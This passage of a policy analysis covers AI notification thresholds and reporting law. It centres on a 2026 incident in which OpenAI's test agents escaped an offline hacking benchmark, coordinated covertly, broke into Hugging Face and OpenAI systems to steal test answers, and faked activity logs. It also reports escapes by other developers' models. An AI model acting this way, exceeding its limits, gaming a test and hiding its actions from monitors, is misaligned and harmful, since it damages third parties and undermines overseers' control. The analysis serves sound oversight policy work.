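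Anthropic's figures suggest that a threshold of 10^27 operations is far too high to catch most Claude models, but Sacks is right that falling costs will bring more start-ups above any fixed threshold. A lower threshold that applied only to companies with high revenue or research spending would still exempt most start-ups.

### Triggers based on capability

A law could instead require notice when testing shows that a model has dangerous abilities. This is closer to what officials care about, but it can't give them notice before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A developer could also delay giving notice by putting off the test, unless the law set a testing schedule.

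Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, is available earlier. Lower perplexity means better prediction. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggests basing shared safety standards on it. He proposes it for limits that developers adopt themselves, but a law could use it as a trigger for notification. Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when training methods improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the AI evaluator METR who prefers it to compute for this reason.

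Its weakness is that it leaves out most of what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures from Kaplan's article that compare OpenAI's results with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

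A trigger set at 0.89 would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found a similar effect in reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best such models overall. Companies also measure perplexity on different texts (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026), so a legal trigger would require a common test.

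Kaplan would rather test finished models and also check how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These tests would suit a second notice after training, but could not replace the first notice.

### Triggers based on internal use

The simplest way to cover unreleased models would be to require large developers to give notice when they first use a new model for their own work. They know this date regardless of how much compute they used to train the model or how it scored on tests.

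A more ambitious trigger would depend on how much of a company's research is done by AI. Anthropic already publishes such a measure, with levels from zero, where AI has no part in the work, to five, where it works fully autonomously. At level four, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at level four rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

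A law could require notice when that share passes 25%, for example. But Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring it, and a company could stay below the threshold by classifying its tasks differently. Compute use is easier to record. The experts advising Newsom recommend that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

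### Powers to change the threshold

The European Commission can adjust its threshold and designate models below it, which lets the EU correct its mistakes, but Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for regular adjustments. California reviews its definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a one-year delay is long enough for developers to match a model at the threshold with a sixth of the compute.

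An automatic formula would update the threshold faster but could lower it too far. If a state divided its threshold by six each year, 10^26 would fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years, a level that might cover almost any serious developer. Letting officials designate particular models avoids this problem, provided they hear about those models.

### Why officials cannot spot an unreported run

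Developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. Before Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov guessed that the first Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations to pre-train. If they were among the models that used less than 10^26, as he now thinks likely, his guess was more than three times the true figure. An official using the same public evidence could wrongly accuse a company of hiding a reportable model, or accept a false figure just below the threshold.

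The date of a run is equally hard to check. When Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next pre-training run from November to January, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see training start.

Large developers also have so many chips that a run of 10^26 operations is no longer large for them. In Transformer's article, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. If all of them were Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in less than five days. The run would use about 56 million chip-hours, or 1.3% of the fleet's yearly capacity.

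### What data-center and chip records could add

Cloud companies' billing records are the most promising source. They already show which chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected, and Ansari says this kind of monitoring could be deployed now. The proposed US rule for cloud providers would have used such information, but only for foreign customers. One provider's records leave out chips that a developer owns or rents elsewhere, so a company could split its work among several providers and none would have a full record.

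Software can help identify which jobs are training runs. Ansari cites a classifier that identified them with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the software was wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it would flag 19 of the 20 runs and 49 other jobs.

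Electricity meters can reveal a large data center, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared one. But a climate simulation can use as much power as a training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would confuse the two.

Developers' own logs could be more precise. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies record every job and the chip-hours it used, and that auditors check the records. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That may be good enough for their purpose, which is to shift computing away from research that makes models more capable. But it is much too large an error for finding a single run, because 6% of the yearly capacity in the OpenAI example would be enough for four runs of 10^26 operations. To find one, auditors would have to examine individual jobs and compare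 them with power and network records.

Chips could eventually count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari considers them easy to tamper with because they were built for finding faults. Purpose-built meters would be more secure, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so regulators could not rely on them before the early 2030s.

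## The 2026 Hugging Face hack as a test of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, and the EU had required reports of serious incidents for almost a year. OpenAI notified the European Commission of the hack, but California officials concluded that the company did not have to report it to them.

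### The hack and the missed warnings

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them. In the test, ExploitGym, models try to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave messages for one another and get online, then searched for solutions to tasks they could not solve. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers there. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

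The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
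|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they decide not to stop the test | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| July 5 | OpenAI responds to an outage that the agents caused, and later resumes testing | OpenAI's security team |
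| July 10–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, once it detected the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its test | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that agents were communicating, although another team had seen them do so in May. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to this test. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

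This history shows a difficulty with any law whose deadline depends on what a company knows. New York's 72-hour reporting period will start once a developer has learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. At OpenAI, different groups of employees each had some of the facts, and nobody put them together until July 20.

### How the details became public

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its co-founder Clement Delangue later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, DW reported.

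In its first public account on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the hack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the research model as a "pre-release model". A week later, it clarified that the model was an internal prototype and disclosed that agents had also used exposed credentials to access four accounts on other services. Hugging Face published a much fuller account around the same time. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts that account with OpenAI's brief update.

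On August 5, OpenAI researchers disclosed at a security conference that agents had broken into the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The public did not learn of the missed warnings from May and June until August 26, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, published a 91-page analysis the same day.

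OpenAI had requested this outside review and limited its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the review covered July 7 to 13, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says it covered June 26 to July 13. Neither period includes May. Mission Local adds that the reviewers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how well the company had investigated and fixed them. The reviewers could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether managers should have stopped the test in June.

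Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the reviewers had done a good job, but that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question. Whether a report was late would usually depend on the answer, and OpenAI, the company under suspicion, had kept the question out of the review.

### Applying California's definition

SB 53 arguably did not require OpenAI to report the hack, according to Arnold and Llerena's (2026) *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary written soon after OpenAI's disclosure. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does, so their laws would have the same gap.

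The definition covers only frontier models, and Arnold and Llerena assume that OpenAI's two models qualify.

Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The hack injured nobody and caused far less than catastrophic damage, so none of the three applies. This is most striking for loss of control, because OpenAI's agents clearly did things that no one at the company had authorized.

That leaves deception of the developer, which has three elements.

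One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that this was possible, since the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might just have used every available means of solving the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This finding makes the case for deception much stronger, but it became public 37 days after OpenAI traced the hack to its models. If the hack had been reportable, the report would have been due after 15 days, on August 4.

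The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is arguably met, because ExploitGym was designed to measure whether models can hack a target in a controlled environment, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that is too broad a reading of the exception.

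The exception would better fit another episode KQED describes. In April, a researcher testing an early version of Anthropic's Mythos asked it to escape from a sealed-off system and report back. The model succeeded, then found a way onto the wider internet. Any deception in the escape would probably fall under the exception, but deception in what followed might not.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. The hack caused limited financial harm, far below the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. It did show that the models were better at hacking than people had realized, but most improvements in a model make the potential consequences of its actions more serious.

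There is also a decent argument that the hack had to be reported. It involved two of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, though not on the scale the definition requires. OpenAI called the hack a "warning shot", and agents that can take over a technology company's servers might be able to do the same to a hospital's. The word "demonstrates" could also refer to what an incident reveals about future risk, rather than the damage it did. Still, a company could defend a decision not to report fairly easily.

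It would need a good argument against only one of the three elements to claim that the duty didn't apply. If its lawyers gave each element an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance that the duty applied would be one in eight.

### Cal OES's defense of a narrow duty

On August 10, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. METR published its findings on the faked logs 16 days later, so unless OpenAI had shared them privately, Cal OES had reached its view without them. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

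A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, because an emergency office has little use for reports about phishing emails and stolen laptops at AI companies. But in this case the developer's own models carried out the attack. The law could require a report whenever a developer's model breaks into someone else's computers and still exclude ordinary security breaches.

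Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a developer to know things that only an investigation can establish. They argue that developers should not need this information before they report, because "the purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information." The Hugging Face case supports their argument, since the best public evidence of deception came from a weeks-long review that no law required.

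### What Arnold and Llerena would change

Arnold and Llerena would make the theft of a model or a loss of control reportable even if it harmed no one. They would also require reports of other events likely to change how officials or the public understand the risks. These include unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. They think broad coverage is reasonable because state laws require such short reports. Today's narrow definitions could apply to more burdensome disclosures.

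"Unexpected" is at least as open to argument as "deceptive", though, and the developer would be the first to interpret it. Arnold and Llerena propose giving a regulator limited power to refine the definition as officials learn which events matter. New York's DIGIT office can already make some rules about reporting, but changing California's definition takes a new law.

They would also require much more detail, including:

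- how difficult it was for the models to escape
- which instructions and incentives they had
- whether the company had seen similar behavior before
- how quickly it detected the breach and told the victims
- when and how it plans to use the models again

The short report that Cal OES requires would cover hardly any of these questions, but OpenAI answered several in its August account. Among other things, it disclosed that before the hack none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. A regulator who knew this would look at how companies train models and what they ask the models to do, as well as at network security.

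OpenAI provided these details voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, companies that share more attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena would give officials the power to investigate, because nobody can list in advance everything a report on a new kind of incident should contain.

To keep costs down, they suggest that a developer could send a simple notice while it is still dealing with an incident and a full report afterward. For less urgent matters, including models used internally, they favor periodic reports. They warn that if a duty to report arises only from a company's own risk assessments, the law must set minimum requirements for those assessments, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting by assessing less.

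They also want states to share reports with federal officials, who have more expertise in national security. Federal officials could also learn about incidents at American companies from the EU, because Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows confidentiality agreements for sharing information with other countries.

### OpenAI's notice to the European Commission

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed on July 23 that OpenAI had notified the Commission about the hack, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. He declined to give details. Reuters reported that OpenAI had informed the Commission before going public. OpenAI had connected the hack to its test only on July 20, so its first notice probably arrived on July 20 or 21. The five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches under the EU's Code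 of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, would have fallen on July 25.

Regnier did not specify the legal basis in the confirmation, but it was very likely Article 55, which requires serious incidents to be reported to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* later described the notice as a report to that office.

OpenAI's prompt notice is modest evidence that the EU's duty works, because the Commission could not yet impose fines. Its enforcement powers did not begin until August 2. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI was about to admit responsibility, so OpenAI had little reason not to tell the Commission. A harder test would be an incident that nobody outside the company had noticed.

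Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the hack. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the hack probably falls outside the duty because Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a closed test and attacks real systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this hack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

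The strongest reason to treat the hack as reportable is that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model was a released product, available in Europe, whose provider must report serious incidents. If only the research model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a much better claim to the exemption, even though the damage could have been almost the same.

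The EU's duty still fits the hack better than California's does. The Code lists cyberattacks among the breaches that companies must report, even when an attack involves no deception or risk of catastrophe.

### Two incidents that raised doubts about the EU's duty

In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which its agents took over a German website and used it to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Next Web's account seems more reliable because it cites a named official. But without a filing date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company filed its report before or after journalists found out.

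On September 11, independent researchers publicly alleged another incident, in which OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about this and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempt.

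If OpenAI's account is right, there may have been no serious harm to report. Euractiv suggests that the company might be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The AI Act allows for such a reading, and the company also makes the initial judgment about what its agents did.

According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said in September that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended model behavior. This is fair for public disclosure but less convincing for disclosure to regulators, because the Code already set deadlines and required contents for reports on incidents that cause serious harm.

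### Would SB 1047 have covered the hack?

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. He said the bill had several ways to trigger a state response.

The hack fits two of SB 1047's four kinds of safety incident. The agents acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, since OpenAI had asked them to hack practice targets, not Hugging Face. The technical controls meant to keep them offline also failed seriously. The bill's definition of an incident did not require deception and had no exception for tests.

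But an incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a highly damaging cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued, as it could under SB 53, that stealing test answers from a technology company is very different from attacking a power grid. It might also have disputed whether the models exceeded the bill's compute and cost thresholds. The case for a report would have been stronger than under SB 53, and Wiener's claim is plausible but not certain.

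A report on the hack itself would have done little for the public, because counting 72 hours from July 20, it would have been due on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. If the alert on June 27 had triggered the duty, the state would have received a report by June 30, ten days before the agents started breaking into Hugging Face. However, staff saw no need to stop the test, so they probably would not have thought that it increased the risk of a critical harm.

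SB 1047's annual audits might have helped more. Calvin, whose organization sponsored the bill, told Mission Local that the bill would have let California start setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to take further measures against loss of control. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI did not apply its monitoring software to tests with the safeguards off. But the bill would not have prevented the test, because even its ban on using dangerous models allowed evaluations.

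Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret doing so and that regulation should be federal. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill, but since the hack they have called for SB 53 to be strengthened. A spokesperson for Newsom responded that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### How the public learned of other developers' incidents

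In July, KQED cautioned that Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers might have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Within about two months, Google and Meta both confirmed having had such incidents.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had disclosed a fourth incident by September 9, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and UK government testers reported a separate one. Meta confirmed an incident in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's followed in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

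GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that agents broke into, and the developers themselves. Mandatory reports are mostly confidential, so their absence from this list does not prove that companies filed none. But none of these routes is dependable. Hugging Face could detect and analyze a sophisticated attack, but the owner of an abandoned website might never notice one. Most of the developers' disclosures came after OpenAI's, when it had become less embarrassing to admit to an incident and riskier to hide one.

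### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State attorneys general could seek information from OpenAI without a reporting law. In late August, Alabama's subpoenaed the company, and others asked it to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena a month after announcing an investigation. It covered the Hugging Face hack, other incidents and cybersecurity risks, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

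Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. According to NPR, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Under Cal OES's reading of SB 53, OpenAI probably did not have to report most of these incidents unless they injured someone. California seems to have obtained information through a legal investigation that its reporting law did not require, but only after the Hugging Face hack gave Bonta a reason to ask.

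The lawsuit rests on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not depend on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The state can therefore cite the danger of cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids even though Cal OES concluded that the hack was not reportable. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its products, having poor security, stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. It wants the court to order OpenAI to stop these practices and pay damages.

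OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that all the major developers had found. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google lend some support to his first claim, but they are not evidence against the allegations that OpenAI misled the public and obstructed the investigation.

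## How penalties and signed certifications have worked in other reporting regimes

By early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor California had announced a fine for failing to report an AI incident. Reporting duties for carmakers, banks and insurers are much older, and regulators have punished companies for late, incomplete and false reports. Researchers have also measured how well some of these duties work.

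### Cruise's incomplete crash reports

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a majority-owned subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

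A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, required Cruise to report such a crash within a day and update the report on the tenth day. The form called for a written description of events before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, signed in September 2024, Cruise did not mention the dragging in either report. It first described the dragging in an updated report on November 3, a month after the crash.

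NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the full recording, which Cruise had sent on October 3, before filing its first report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging only from another government agency, according to Luu's summary of a law firm's report on the affair.

That report, which Cruise commissioned and published, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. It describes a plan to play the video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them.

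Cruise later accepted a harsher account of its written report. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The two accounts do not quite contradict each other, since the law firm looked mainly at the briefings. But a regulator would be unwise to rely solely on a company's own review to determine what the company intended.

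Four authorities imposed sanctions.

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

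The payments total about $2.1 million. For the smallest, Claims Journal (2024) reports that the commission charged $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information.

The suspension almost certainly hurt Cruise more than the fines. It stopped the company's driverless service in California, and Cruise then paused its operations nationwide. The chief executive and 11 others left. The DMV acted on safety concerns as well as complaints about disclosure. Still, a regulator has much more leverage over a company that needs its permission to operate. SB 53 does not let California take a frontier model off the market if its developer hides an incident, though the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in extreme cases.

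NHTSA also used the settlement to get information it had not been receiving. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report where its cars had driven, how their software had changed, which traffic laws they had broken, and how it judged their safety. Cruise had already reviewed its old crash reports and amended four of them. If an AI developer hid an incident, an order to review past incidents and report regularly might be more useful to officials than a $1 million penalty.

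The detailed form also helped prosecutors, because NHTSA had asked specifically what happened after the crash and they could point to a question that Cruise had not fully answered. California asks AI developers only for a short, plain statement of what happened. If a developer wrote that a model "gained access to an outside server" but left out that the model then deleted the logs, officials would have trouble showing that the report broke a rule. A few set questions, such as what the model did after staff first tried to stop it, would make omissions much easier to prove.

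A duty to correct the report would also help. NHTSA's order required Cruise to update its report when it received materially new information, whereas updates are optional in California and New York.

### New York's 72-hour notices and signed certifications

The closest precedent for New York's AI law comes from the same department, the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS). Since 2017, NYDFS has had a cybersecurity rule for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it supervises. NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), which amended the rule, requires a company to notify the department within 72 hours of determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred, and then to report material changes and new information.

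By April 15 each year, the company must also send the department either a certification that it materially complied with the rule during the previous year or an acknowledgment that it did not. In an acknowledgment, the company must list the sections it failed to follow and say when it will fix the problems. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must sign the document, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years.

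Before the 2023 amendment, the rule provided only for a certification of compliance. The second option is a sensible improvement because an executive who discovers a problem in March no longer has to choose between signing a false statement and missing the deadline. It also gives the department a list of weaknesses that companies themselves have found.

Three settlements show how the department has enforced these duties. In the most recent, Delta Dental agreed in April 2026 to pay $2.25 million. WilmerHale's *Incident Response and Data Retention Protocols at Center of NYDFS Enforcement Action* (2026) recounts that the insurer noticed suspicious activity in its file-transfer software on June 1, 2023, and found evidence on July 6 that hackers had stolen files. Its investigators finished their review on November 27, and it notified the department on December 15. If the 72 hours started with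 the July discovery, notice was due on July 9 and arrived 159 days late. The department also faulted the company for its data retention policies and for lacking a response plan that properly covered its duty to report.

Residential Mortgage Services settled with New York's Department of Financial Services for $1.5 million in March 2021, having never reported that an intruder got into an employee's email in 2019. According to Arnold & Porter's *NYDFS Continues Tough Enforcement of New York's Cybersecurity Regulation* (2021), the company blocked the intruder but never checked which customers' data the emails contained. The department learned of the break-in during an examination, when it asked whether the company had submitted any incident notices. It also faulted the security chief's certification of compliance, because the company had not done the full risk assessment that the department's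 cybersecurity rule requires.

A month later, the department announced a $3 million settlement with National Securities. Alston & Bird report that the company had disclosed two incidents to other regulators but not to NYDFS, and that the department accused it of falsely certifying its compliance for 2018.

The Delta Dental case shows the risk an AI developer would take by finishing its investigation before reporting an incident. New York's AI law is even clearer that reporting can't wait, since its 72-hour deadline can start once the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But the department's new AI office could not bring a case like this itself, because only the Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to report an incident.

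New York's AI fines also look small next to these penalties. The insurer Delta Dental paid $2.25 million, while the maximum for a frontier developer's first violation is $1 million. The comparison is slightly unfair because Delta Dental's penalty covered several failings. The settlement barred the company from recovering the money from an insurer or deducting it from its taxes, which makes a fine of any size a heavier financial burden.

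In the Residential Mortgage case, the certification gave the department another violation to charge, but an examiner's question revealed the break-in. Certifications probably work best when someone checks them. They may also help before any check, because an executive who has to sign has a reason to ask staff for evidence. The settlements can't show how often that happens, since companies that certified truthfully don't appear in them. In all three settlements, the company paid the penalty, so the person signing may worry less about the consequences.

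California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a signed annual statement from AI developers, but SB 53 does not. If a state added this requirement, New York's choice between certifying compliance and admitting noncompliance would suit AI well. A developer could certify that it had reviewed its records and reported every critical safety incident, or admit that it had not reviewed some of its internal tests.

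A certification about a model's risk would be harder to enforce than one about whether a financial company did a risk assessment. The company either did the assessment or did not, but an AI executive could honestly believe that a model's deception had not "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a prosecutor would struggle to prove otherwise. A certification that staff had reviewed the logs of every internal test would be much easier to check.

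### Uber's concealed data breach

In late 2016, hackers told Uber they had copied data on what turned out to be about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating the company's security after an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified in that investigation days before the hackers made contact. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards people for reporting security flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Uber disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive.

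In 2018, Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* reports that the company accepted responsibility for its staff concealing the breach from the FTC. A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

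Sullivan's conviction is a rare example of an individual being punished for a company's failure to report, but he did more than miss a deadline. The FTC had an open investigation, and the false agreements made a theft look like ordinary security research. Without those two facts, a manager at an AI company who quietly decides that an incident is not reportable would be in a very different legal position.

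That could change once officials start investigating. California's Attorney General has subpoenaed OpenAI, and anyone who hides or falsifies evidence during an official investigation risks prosecution, even if the event under investigation isn't an incident as SB 53 defines it. The threat of prosecution is therefore strongest for companies that officials already suspect.

### How well reporting duties work

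The best-known measurement of a notification law's effect also concerns data breaches. US states adopted these laws in different years, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not. Using identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, it estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

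This is a modest but useful effect for a law that mainly requires companies to send letters. The data are incomplete, though, because many victims never complain to the FTC. Publicity about a new law might also encourage more of them to complain, which would hide part of any improvement.

The finding is also weak evidence about confidential reports. People who receive a breach letter can watch their accounts or freeze their credit, and companies may improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of sending one. A report to Cal OES has neither effect unless officials pass on a warning or take action. Depending on what the authorities do with them, AI incident reports might still prevent more harm than breach letters, for example by revealing a flaw that several developers share.

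Evidence from hospitals suggests that many required reports are never filed. *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, used doctors' reviews of a sample of Medicare patients' records to identify harm from medical care. About 12% of the harmful events met a state's requirements for mandatory reporting, but hospitals had reported only about 1% of all the events, or roughly one in 12 of those they should have reported.

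The hospitals' own incident systems had missed most of the events that went unreported to the states, so concealment was apparently not the main cause of the underreporting. Larger fines would do little to improve detection directly, though they might persuade managers to spend more on training and monitoring.

AI developers could be better than hospitals at finding incidents, because they can record what a model does and use software to search the records. But at OpenAI, several teams each knew part of what led to the Hugging Face hack, and nobody combined the facts in time. If a law requires companies to report incidents but not to look for them, many incidents will probably go unreported.

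### Immunity for people who report

Aviation regulators have tried to get more reports by punishing fewer of the people who report. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe events in confidence. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes names before sharing the information.

Under the Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or a license suspension by filing a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have had a clean record for the previous five years. The agency can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source.

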